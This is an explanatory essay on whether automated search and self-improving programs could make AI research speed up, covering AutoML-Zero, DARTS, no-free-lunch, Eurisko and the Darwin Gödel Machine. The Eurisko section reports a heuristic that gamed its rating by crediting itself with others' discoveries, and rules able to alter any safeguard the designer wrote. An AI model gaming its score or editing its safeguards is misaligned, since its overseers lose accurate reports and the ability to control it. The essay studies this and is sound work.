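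The size of the design space better separates the runs with jumps from those without. The five spaces without jumps all have fewer than 300,000 points, and the nine with jumps all have more than a million. This is probably because an optimiser with an effective intelligence of 200 examines up to about 80,000 points per step in one dimension and 320,000 in three. In the small spaces, that is enough to find the highest peak almost at once, so there is no higher peak to jump to later.

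The model shows that smooth growth in resources can produce sudden gains in capability, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen in AI research. niplav listed several faults in the model. Its scores lie close together, whereas most real algorithms are useless and a few are excellent. The space of programs probably looks more like an endlessly branching tree than a grid. The optimiser also searches the same points repeatedly, which a sensible researcher wouldn't do. niplav later commented that they no longer endorsed the post very much.

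Two further simplifications affect speed. The model ignores testing time, so the optimiser examines 300,000 algorithms as quickly as three. The scores also have a maximum, so growth in every run must eventually fall back to 0.1%, the rate at which resources grow, however fast it was earlier.

niplav's assumption about search would have a large effect in a pool without a maximum. If the number of fresh, independent draws per month rose with the square of A instead of in proportion to A, acceleration would require only a Pareto index below 2, rather than below 1. How much better a smarter researcher searches could therefore matter as much as how rare good ideas are.

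### Harder ideas and growing workforces

The best-known evidence that good ideas become rarer comes from a 2020 paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Effort was rising substantially almost everywhere, while the progress each researcher produced was falling sharply. The paper's main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

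There are objections to this reading. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the work, asks why a constant number of people should be expected to produce a constant percentage gain. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first did. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* instead attributes slow productivity growth in the wider economy to good ideas becoming harder to sell. That would matter less inside an AI company, which can use a better training method without finding a buyer for it.

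In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this evidence to argue against the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Besides Moore's law, he cites drug development, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because "the underlying problem of fishing-out is a feature of problems, not agents". Even a slow decline would compound into a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

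Thorstad is probably right that AI systems can't escape the decline in research productivity, but that decline is in what a fixed amount of research produces, and an automated workforce can grow. Bloom and colleagues attribute past exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset falling productivity. Under full automation, improvements in AI could supply those increases.

The number of automated researchers also doubles each time software does. Suppose that λ is 1 and software has doubled ten times, so there are 1,024 times as many researchers. If β is 0.5, each researcher contributes 1/32 as much percentage growth as at the start, but total progress is 32 times as fast. If β is 1.5, each contributes about 1/33,000 as much, and total progress is 1/32 as fast.

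Moore's law is an example of falling research productivity with a high r. Thorstad dates the eighteenfold decline to 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, which implies an r of about 5. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity therefore need not stall a process whose output carries out further research. The figure isn't a forecast for AI, though, because denser chips do not design their successors and each new generation has needed more expensive factories.

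Thorstad has a stronger argument about whether growth can be sustained. The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that more intelligent systems are always proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad objects that one case from the early days of computing, when most easy discoveries still lay ahead, can't show that the relationship holds over many rounds of improvement. His objection also weakens the reply about growing workforces where the growth is supposed to come from smarter researchers, but less so where it comes from efficiency, which adds researchers without making them smarter.

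He also cites findings that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The gains in chess and Go look linear partly because of the rating scale, since a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in playing strength. There is no equally natural way to convert the gains in protein folding and weather prediction. But all these findings measure the returns to computing power, not to research.

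The draws model supports Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth in another way. With a Pareto distribution that has no upper limit, r stays constant forever, but real software can't be infinitely efficient, so the true distribution must end somewhere. If it were a Pareto distribution that stopped at 1,000 times today's quality, researchers would at first make much the same discoveries as if it never stopped. They would estimate the same r from those early results and have almost no warning of where the improvements run out.

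## How automated search gets lost in large design spaces

In the draws model, one test gives no information about where to look next, which makes a large design space almost hopeless to search. Suppose a program has 20 instructions, each with 100 options, only one of which is right. There are then 100^20 = 10^40 possible versions. If the score stays at zero until all 20 instructions are right, the searcher can only try one version after another. But if each correct instruction raises the score, the searcher can find them one at a time, and 20 × 100 = 2,000 tests are enough.

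Many real problems lie between these extremes, because some parts of a design only work together. The table shows what happens if the score rises only when a whole group of instructions is right. It assumes 100 million tests a second, about the top speed of the fastest search described below.

| Instructions that must be right together | Tests needed at most | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.02 milliseconds |
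| 2 | 100,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 5 | 4 × 10^10 | about 7 minutes |
| 10 | 2 × 10^20 | about 63,000 years |
| 20 | 10^40 | about 3 × 10^24 years |

Testing a thousand times faster lets a searcher find groups only one or two instructions larger. In a space like this, an automated workforce would gain little from extra tests unless it also had better information about where to look.

### Good designs can be too rare

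Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020) measured how rare good designs are in a space of machine-learning programs. Their paper, *AutoML-Zero*, tested whether a search could put together a complete learning algorithm from basic mathematics. Each program in the space has three parts: one sets up the variables, one makes a prediction, and one adjusts the variables once given the right answer. The instructions come from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines and multiplying matrices. The researchers excluded derivatives and everything specific to machine learning. They scored each program by training it on a set of examples and measuring its predictions on others.

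"AutoML-Zero: Evolving Machine Learning Algorithms From Scratch" first tested random search on an easy task, in which a program had to learn to predict a weighted sum of eight inputs. To give random search a chance, the experiment allowed only the operations that a solution needs and fixed the length of each part of the program to that of a known solution. Even then, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard hand-written method. The paper reports that good programs for a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10^12.

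They then compared random search with evolutionary search, which improves a population of programs in cycles. In each cycle, the computer picks a few programs at random, copies the best one, randomly changes the copy and deletes the oldest program in the population. With the same number of tests, evolutionary search succeeded five times as often as random search on the easy task. This understates its advantage, because the researchers counted at most one success per evolutionary run. The advantage grew rapidly as the tasks became harder, and once the data no longer followed a weighted sum, random search found no solutions.

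Evolutionary search did find solutions there. The researchers used small neural networks with random weights to generate the data. When they scored programs on data from one network, the search produced a program with that network's weights written into its code. When they used 100 networks with different weights, fixed weights no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to change each weight to reduce the error. This is impressive, but the researchers had made the search much easier by allowing only the 14 operations that such a program needs and fixing its length at 33 instructions.

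A more open experiment allowed nearly all the operations, let program length vary and started from empty programs. The programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in small images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. Each run used 10,000 processor cores for five days. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program did better than a simple hand-designed neural network on pairs of object types that the search had not used. On full-size images, the hand-designed network classified 82.22% correctly and the best program 84.06%. That program used several techniques that researchers had invented separately, such as adding up the weights from different stages of training.

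Good programs were extremely rare. Real and colleagues attribute the advantage over random search to intermediate discoveries, each of which raised the score and gave the search something to build on. Even so, at the speeds the researchers give, one run tested roughly 10^13 programs, each in a fraction of a millisecond. If every test had been a one-minute training run, the same search would have taken the 10,000 cores about 1,900 years. The search produced a program slightly better than a very simple neural network, and the design space could not express the convolutions used in most image recognition at the time.

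The rarity of useful programs also depends on where the search starts. They may be one in a trillion across the whole space and still be common among close variants of a program that already works. In further experiments, the researchers started from the working neural network instead of an empty program. When they shortened the training, all 30 runs produced a program that takes smaller steps as training goes on, a standard technique. Only 3 of 30 runs did so when training was ten times longer.

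Lion is an optimiser, a rule for changing a network's weights at each step of training. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched a space of programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They first tested more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW, a standard optimiser. They then found Lion with an evolutionary search that started from copies of AdamW. This search easily beat random search and also beat a search that could change only AdamW's constants, although both alternatives used four times as much compute.

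Even from this starting point, about nine in ten of the programs the search generated did the same calculation as an earlier one. The researchers detected these duplicates, so they needed to test only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in each run. Results also varied widely between runs, so they did several and then restarted from the best program found. In total, the search used as much computing as one TPU, Google's chip for machine learning, does in about 3,000 days.

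The researchers had to simplify the winning program, partly by hand, to get the short algorithm called Lion. Lion mixes the current gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce the error, with a running average of earlier gradients. It keeps only the sign of the result, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. It improved the accuracy of some image models by up to two percentage points and cut the compute needed for one kind of pretraining by a factor of up to five. However, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage on some large language and image-text datasets.

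The optimiser Lion is a success for automated search. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) rates it as equal or superior to the Adam family on several large tasks. The gain could also feed back into AI research, since the next search has to train networks too. But Lion is close to what people already had. The search started from AdamW, and a hand-designed optimiser called signSGD had already used the sign of the gradient, with a different rule for the running average. Lion is evidence that automated search can find a valuable variant of a good design, which is much easier than finding a good design from nothing.

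### The score can lead the wrong way

A search that starts from a good design may get stuck near it. Suppose changing two of a program's instructions together would improve it, but changing either one alone would make it worse. A search that accepts only improvements will reject each change and stop. The program is a local optimum, better than all its near variants but worse than some designs further away. Evolutionary search can sometimes escape, because a population can keep a slightly worse program long enough for the second change to occur. The further apart the two good designs are, the less likely this becomes.

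A deceptive score is worse, because it rewards steps that lead away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary search tried to find a network that steered it to the exit. The obvious score is how close the robot ends up to the exit. But a robot stuck in a dead end just across a wall from the exit gets a high score. A robot on the right path may first have to move away from the exit, which lowers its score, so the search discards it.

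The alternative, novelty search, rewarded a controller if its robot ended up somewhere earlier robots had not, regardless of how close that was to the exit. Once many robots had reached the dead end, reaching it again earned no reward, so the search moved on to other parts of the maze and eventually found the exit. Novelty search clearly outperformed the search that rewarded closeness, both in the maze and in a second experiment with a two-legged walking robot. In the harder mazes, rewarding closeness almost always failed.

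Novelty search works unusually well in a maze because the number of places to go is limited, so a search that keeps reaching new ones must eventually find the exit. A program with 10^40 versions can be new in far more ways, almost all of them useless. Someone also has to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' final positions, which makes sense only if you already know that the task is to reach a particular place. One less drastic remedy is to split an objective into parts and score them separately. This can preserve designs that do well on only one part, and it sometimes solves deceptive problems without any reward for novelty.

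The maze experiments are most relevant to AI research as a warning about distant goals. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, more ambitious objectives have less informative gradients. If every current system scores zero on a test, the test can't show which is closest to success. Researchers then have to rely on an easier proxy test, which may be deceptive.

The best-known deceptive search problem in machine learning arose unintentionally in neural architecture search, which looks for good network architectures automatically. The straightforward method trains each candidate network separately, which takes a lot of computation. In 2019, Liu, Simonyan and Yang published DARTS (differentiable architecture search), which needs much less because it puts all the options into one large network and trains them together. Each connection in this network combines several operations,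 such as a convolution, a pooling step and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. Every operation has a weight that sets how much it contributes. For example, the output might be 0.5 times the result of the convolution, plus 0.3 times that of the skip connection and 0.2 times that of the pooling step. Gradient descent adjusts these weights during training, and at the end DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection.

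*DARTS+* (2019) reports that longer searches choose networks with more skip connections, which makes the networks shallow and their performance poor. Changing the learning rate or adding penalties only delayed this collapse. According to *Differentiable Architecture Search with Random Features* (2022), after a very long search of about 200 passes through the data, every connection in the network's main building block can become a skip connection. Zela and colleagues documented the same problem in a 2020 paper. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) cites their work and reports five runs of DARTS in which the chosen networks with more skip connections tended to make more errors.

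The collapse happens because a skip connection is an option for the final network and also helps to train the large network, by letting gradients pass through many layers without fading. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), a survey, describes a mathematical result that the large network learns faster the more weight it gives to skip connections. A larger weight therefore reduces the error during the search, even where a convolution would be more useful in the final network. In the experiments in *DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), skip connections became dominant even when they started at a disadvantage.

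Researchers have since found several ways to prevent this. One is to stop the search early, for example when the curvature of the error surface passes a threshold, but Chu and colleagues point out that a badly chosen threshold can reject good networks. They instead added a separate skip connection to help with training, so that the skip connection competing for a place in the final network no longer got credit for that help. Another approach trains the large network as before but ignores the weights when choosing operations, and instead measures how much the network's performance drops when each operation is removed. According to the 2023 survey, the abundance of skip connections is harmful only if the weights are used to choose operations, so the large network still contained useful information that the weights did not reflect.

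With DARTS, a longer search gave worse results. This matters for the speed of AI research because an automated researcher that put ten times the effort into a search guided by a similar score could end up further from a good design. People found the remedies by training the chosen networks separately, noticing that they performed badly and working out why. AI systems might be able to do this too, but only if they use some of their compute to check the final result instead of improving the score.

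### Well-prepared spaces leave little to find

The collapse of DARTS is especially striking because good networks were not rare in the space it searched. Random search could find them.

The first architecture searches of the late 2010s used enormous amounts of compute. The search that produced the image network NASNet-A took 2,000 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 2,000 days, and the one that produced AmoebaNet-B took 3,150. Researchers often compared later methods with very weak random-search baselines, in one case a single random architecture. Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search more fairly in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, using the same design space as the search method DARTS and a similar amount of compute.

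One of their baselines trained many random architectures for a short time, dropped the worst and kept training the rest, which let them try more than 700 on the image task. The other trained one set of weights shared by all architectures, used those weights to score thousands of random architectures, then trained only the most promising from scratch. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over repeated training runs of the final network.

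| Search method | Test error | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B, evolutionary search | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| NASNet-A, reinforcement learning | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 9 |
| Earlier random baseline, 24 architectures | 3.29% | 4 |

AmoebaNet-B and NASNet-A came from different design spaces, so only the other four results are directly comparable. DARTS did slightly better than random search, but by less than the earlier baseline suggested. It beat random search with shared weights by 0.07 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs of the same network. But when Li and Talwalkar repeated their random search five more times, the average error over all six searches was 2.92%, so the result in the table is somewhat better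 than is typical for this method.

The results were similar on next-word prediction, which is scored by perplexity (lower is better). Random search with shared weights scored 55.5, compared with 55.7 for the published DARTS result. A second random search did worse, scoring 56.5. A network designed by people did better than all three, scoring 54.4.

These experiments show how much work people had done before the search began, not that random search is powerful. The researchers who designed the space had chosen good operations, decided that the network should consist of repeated blocks, and limited how the parts could connect. Real and colleagues describe such spaces as "dense with good solutions". They also cite a 2020 paper by Yang and colleagues to support the point that architecture searches often leave out choices that matter more for performance.

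Random search does well under these conditions because 300 random designs have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of the best 1%, however large the space is. If the best 1% are all nearly as good as the very best, a cleverer method can do little better. But if only one design in 10 million is any good, as in the easy task of *AutoML-Zero*, 300 random designs have a 0.003% chance of including one. Whether the search method matters therefore depends on the tail of the distribution of design quality, which also determines the returns to research in the draws model. In a prepared space, people have already removed most of the bad designs, and the remaining good ones are similar in quality.

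So that researchers could study this with less computation, Ying and colleagues built NAS-Bench-101 in 2019, a table of results for every architecture in one small space. Each network's building block has at most seven nodes and nine connections (*FreeREA*, 2022), with three operations to choose from, which gives 423,624 different architectures. The team trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, so the table covers more than five million trained models (*Omnipresent Yet Overlooked*, 2025). The training took about 120 TPU-years (*A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, 2021). Other researchers can now test a search method by looking up results instead of training networks. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) did the same for a space of 15,625 architectures and compared ten search methods on it.

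Complete tables make comparisons fair, but people can build them only for spaces they have made very small. The 20-instruction program at the start has more than 10^34 times as many possible versions as NAS-Bench-101 has architectures. A method that works well on a table may not help much in a space that nobody has narrowed down.

Architecture search has nevertheless produced good networks. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, AmoebaNet-B has an error of 2.55% on CIFAR-10 with 2.8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while one of the best hand-designed networks needed 26.2 million to reach 2.56%. A later searched network, ProxylessNAS, reached 2.08% with 5.7 million, while the best hand-designed one reached 2.31% with 26 million. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of search if the people who designed the large networks weren't trying to make them small. But matching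 a network's accuracy with about a tenth of the parameters is useful, particularly on devices with little memory.

The searches also came to need much less computation. Finding AmoebaNet-B took 3,150 GPU-days, while the published DARTS search took 5, although its network was slightly less accurate. Real and colleagues credit the reduction to improvements in the design space, while Li and Talwalkar emphasise faster ways of scoring candidates, especially shared weights. In either case, people made the largest gains by changing the design space or the scoring method, not by running the old searches for longer. To speed up this kind of research greatly, AI systems will probably have to make such changes too.

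Some recent systems use AI to design the search space itself. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), an AI planner proposes 10 to 20 parts of a network that could vary, with 4 to 8 alternatives for each, before the search begins. The resulting space contains between about a million and 10^18 architectures, of which the system tests at most 160. Its evolutionary stage starts from 16 architectures: one initial design, ten near variants of it and five random ones. With so few tests, the result must depend heavily on whether the planner chose good alternatives and a good initial design. The paper also includes a test that starts from 16 random architectures, a comparison that early papers in the field often lacked.

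### The no-free-lunch theorem

A prepared space, a good starting point and a helpful score all give the searcher information it would otherwise lack. No search method can do without such information. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible landscape, so a method that beats random search on some landscapes must do worse than random search on others.

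In symbols, let f be a landscape, m the number of different designs tested, and d the list of scores that the tests produce. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over all possible landscapes f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores found, such as the best score after m tests, therefore has the same average for both methods. The theorem assumes a finite number of designs and possible scores. It ignores computing time and doesn't count repeated tests of the same design.

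A small example shows why all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible landscape. If there are three designs, A, B and C, and each scores either 0 or 1, there are eight possible landscapes. A searcher who tests A and B finds a 1 in six of them. So does a searcher who tests A first, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Knowing the first score doesn't help, because among the landscapes that fit it, each remaining design scores 0 as often as 1. The same is true at every step with more designs, so across all landscapes, a method that always moves downhill finds high peaks as often as one that climbs.

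The no free lunch theorem does not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. It implies that no AI system can be better at search when every possible landscape counts equally, but almost all of these landscapes are random noise, in which similar designs have unrelated scores. In the problems that AI researchers work on, similar designs tend to have similar scores. In *AutoML-Zero*, evolutionary search beat random search because a program that differs by one instruction from a good program is much more likely to be good than a random one. If AI research were like the average landscape in the theorem, human researchers could not have done better than chance either.

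Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems have structure, but they argue that the structure helps only if it is known and the search method uses it. A method's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced methods that suit this problem but have no general advantage on others.

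An AI system could meet this condition by studying the results of earlier experiments, working out which changes tend to help, and testing those first. It would then acquire the knowledge that people now supply when they prepare a design space. The theorem still limits what it could gain, because lessons from old problems help only with similar new ones. Wolpert and Macready also argue that, without further assumptions, a search method's results so far on a problem don't justify predicting how it will do on the rest of that problem. A searcher that has learned from many small improvements to existing designs may still know little about where to look for a different kind of design.

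Knowledge of this kind can make an enormous difference, as the program with 10^40 versions shows. Suppose the score gives no partial credit, but the searcher has learned enough to reject 98 of the 100 options for each instruction without testing them. Only 2^20 versions remain, or about a million, and even blind search can test them all. But the search can succeed only if the searcher has kept the correct instruction at every place. If the chance of keeping it is 99% at each place, the correct program is among the remaining million with a probability of 82%. If the chance is 90%, that probability falls to 12%, and in the other 88% of cases, testing every remaining version will not find the correct program.

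## Programs that search for better versions of themselves

In most of the systems described so far, people supplied the knowledge that made the search manageable. A program that improved its own search method could supply that knowledge itself, and each improvement might make the next easier to find.

Computer scientists have tried to build programs that search for better versions of themselves since the 1970s, and most of these programs got better at something. An intelligence explosion depends on whether such programs also improve faster as they go on. A program that scores 20%, then 30% a week later, then 40% a week after that, has improved at a steady rate. If the second gain had taken only three days, its improvement would have sped up.

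### AM and Eurisko

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat presented AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try and judging the result. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of known concepts and theorems within an hour. These included the natural numbers, arithmetic, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 factorises into primes in only one way. AM could create new concepts but not new heuristics, and its old heuristics suited its later discoveries less and less.

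Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, trace much of AM's early success to the way it represented concepts. Each concept was a short Lisp program that checked whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its elements were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got the program for "list of lists", which also makes sense. Many basic mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, so AM started in an unusually rich part of its design space, where a small change to one idea often produced another. As AM built on its discoveries, its search moved out of that part of the space. Its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes stopped producing useful ideas.

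This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it with controlled experiments. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because no follow-up studies established what caused its successes and failures.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts that other heuristics could change. His first attempts at this, in 1976, almost always produced useless rules. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that each heuristic had one large block of code for when to apply it and another for what to do, and either could run to more than a page. Over six years he split these blocks into many small labelled parts and cut their average length from 60 lines to 3. After that, changes often produced valid heuristics. Eurisko could also invent new kinds of label, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found, but Lenat had done the restructuring that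 made the space of heuristics searchable.

In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 worth keeping. Eleven of these were valuable heuristics and seven were new kinds of label. Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time looking for heuristics and labels, or roughly seven hours for each one it found. It found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly.

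Improving the searcher also took a lot of effort. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts with the heuristic before it can evaluate the heuristic itself. Any program that searches for better searchers has a version of this problem.

In principle, Eurisko could change the code that controlled its own search, but its attempts to do so always introduced bugs. Lenat also discovered that one of its first new heuristics had quickly earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. The rules could alter any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually made a small part of the program impossible for them to change.

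Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets for about 1,300 hours and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won the 1981 US tournament, and the journalist George Johnson reported that most of its opponents surrendered within minutes. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

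Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleting bad rules and raising the ratings of good ones. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game. For example, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99.

Some evidence suggests that Eurisko's rules made its later searches faster. For the 1982 tournament, it reused its rule from the year before that nearly extreme designs tend to win, and quickly found a ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. In a simulation of biological evolution, organisms hardly improved when their mutations were random, but improved rapidly once Eurisko's rules guided them. But neither case shows the program using its new rules to find still better rules at an increasing rate.

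### Requiring a proof first

Eurisko judged a change by trying it. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, which would evaluate each change before making it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a program that rewrites its own code once its proof searcher has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility, a measure of how well the program will achieve its goal. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher. In principle, requiring a proof also lets the program avoid local optima, because a proof about long-run results could justify a change that makes the program worse at first.

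A proof is easy to check but usually hard to find, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, as does the number of possible programs. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, groups Gödel machines with other brute-force searches, which would find the best solution in theory but need too much computation to be practical.

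Even with faster computers, a program could rarely prove that a change to itself would help, so one that waited for proof would make very few changes, though also very few mistakes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool might help, or it might confuse a model that is used to a different one. Which happens depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on, so the practical way to find out is to try the tool.

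Yampolskiy collects more than a dozen further arguments that recursive self-improvement can't start or can't continue. Most of them have little to do with speed. One concerns physical limits, for example, but Yampolskiy thinks we are probably still far from them. Some problems, such as playing checkers, have a perfect solution, but AI research is not close to one. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove its own soundness. This is a problem for a machine that must prove that its successor is reliable, but less so for one that relies on tests.

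One of the arguments is a short proof by contradiction. If a program can write a successor that solves a certain problem, then writing the successor is a way for the first program to solve that problem, so the successor isn't more capable. This treats everything a program could eventually do as something it can already do. By that standard, a program that needs a thousand years to solve a problem is as capable as one that needs a minute, so the argument has no bearing on speed.

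An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and it can also be run on its own code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first round might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and that the gains would fall to zero after a few more rounds. These numbers are illustrative, but the reason for the decline is general. A faster compiler applies the same optimisations in less time, and once it has applied them all to itself, running faster doesn't help it find new ones. Self-improvement of this kind stalls unless a gain also widens the range of improvements the program can find.

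Another argument, from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, is that a program can gain very little knowledge by rewriting itself without outside information. If each version writes the next, the first version and the number n are enough to describe version n completely. Specifying n takes about log₂ n bits, so after a million rounds the program contains at most about 20 bits of information that the first version didn't.

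But a program can become much better without containing much more information in this sense. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and programs that started with little else have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves. The computation turned information they already had into a usable form. Mahoney's argument also excludes outside data, which AI researchers use in their experiments. The argument is therefore a weak reason to expect slow progress.

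Two of Yampolskiy's obstacles could slow progress well before any ultimate limit. Small errors that tests miss may build up over many versions until they damage the program or its ability to judge the next version. A program may also become harder to understand as it improves, so that each redesign takes more intelligence than the last. If the difficulty grew faster than the program's ability, progress would slow for the same reason as in the growth equation with r below 1. Yampolskiy does not estimate how quickly either problem grows.

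### Optimisers that train themselves

Machine-learning researchers can build a self-improvement loop with no proofs and very little code. A learned optimiser is a small neural network that does the job of a handwritten optimiser such as AdamW. But it has its own weights, which something must also train.

In 2021 Metz and colleagues at Google started with a population of learned optimisers with random weights and used them to train one another, keeping and copying the more successful ones. Progress was slow at first because the optimisers were very bad at training. As they improved, they trained one another more effectively, and progress accelerated. This process could change the optimisers' weights, but people had fixed the architecture, the training tasks and the method for selecting the best optimisers.

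This is one of the clearest cases in which the rate of improvement itself rose. But the optimisers started with almost no ability, so they had a lot of room to improve, and a random optimiser wastes nearly all the computation it uses. A loop that speeds up while optimisers are becoming competent may behave quite differently once they have to become better than anything people have designed.

VeLO, a much larger learned optimiser that Google researchers published in 2022, shows how hard that second stage can be. Its training took about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times as many chip-days as the search that found Lion. It was meant to work on new problems without tuning and to do better than standard methods. Rezk and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested it independently in 2023 on a public set of benchmark tasks. They found that it needed tuning for each problem, that it did not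 reduce the training error faster than its competitors, and that its final results were not reliably better. An optimiser that is no faster than existing ones can't speed up the next round of research.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models made it possible to revive Lenat's approach, because a model trained on a lot of code can propose changes that usually make sense. Eurisko needed carefully prepared labels to do this, while the newer systems edit ordinary Python.

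In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes any program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code, keeping the language model unchanged and scoring each new version of the improver by how well it improved other programs.

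With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds and came up with well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average result got worse. The loop's effect therefore depends on the model, and if a model's changes to the improver do more harm than good, further rounds add to the damage.

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few new versions. The agent examines the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system tests it on a small set of tasks, then on more if it does well.

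Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds of the search on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and 80 on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents learned to view and edit parts of files instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The table compares the original agent with the best one found, including tests with models and tasks that the search had not used.

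| Where the system searched | Where the agent was tested | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, same model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
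| Polyglot | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Most of the gains carried over to other models and tasks, so the agents had not simply memorised the benchmark. But the size of the gains varied widely. The agent the system found on SWE-bench gained 40 percentage points with one new model and 10 with another, and the one it found on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Making several attempts at each task also uses more computation, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

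To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. In the full system, the better agents wrote the modifications, and progress continued for longer. This is good evidence that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents. The comparison shows that progress lasted longer, but not that it accelerated. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

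Each run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced a new agent about every four hours. Some of that time went to testing, and a more capable agent doesn't make the tests shorter. People also chose the language model, the design of the archive and the rule for selecting parents, and kept them fixed. The best agent matched the best open-source coding agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but fell short of the best closed systems of the time.

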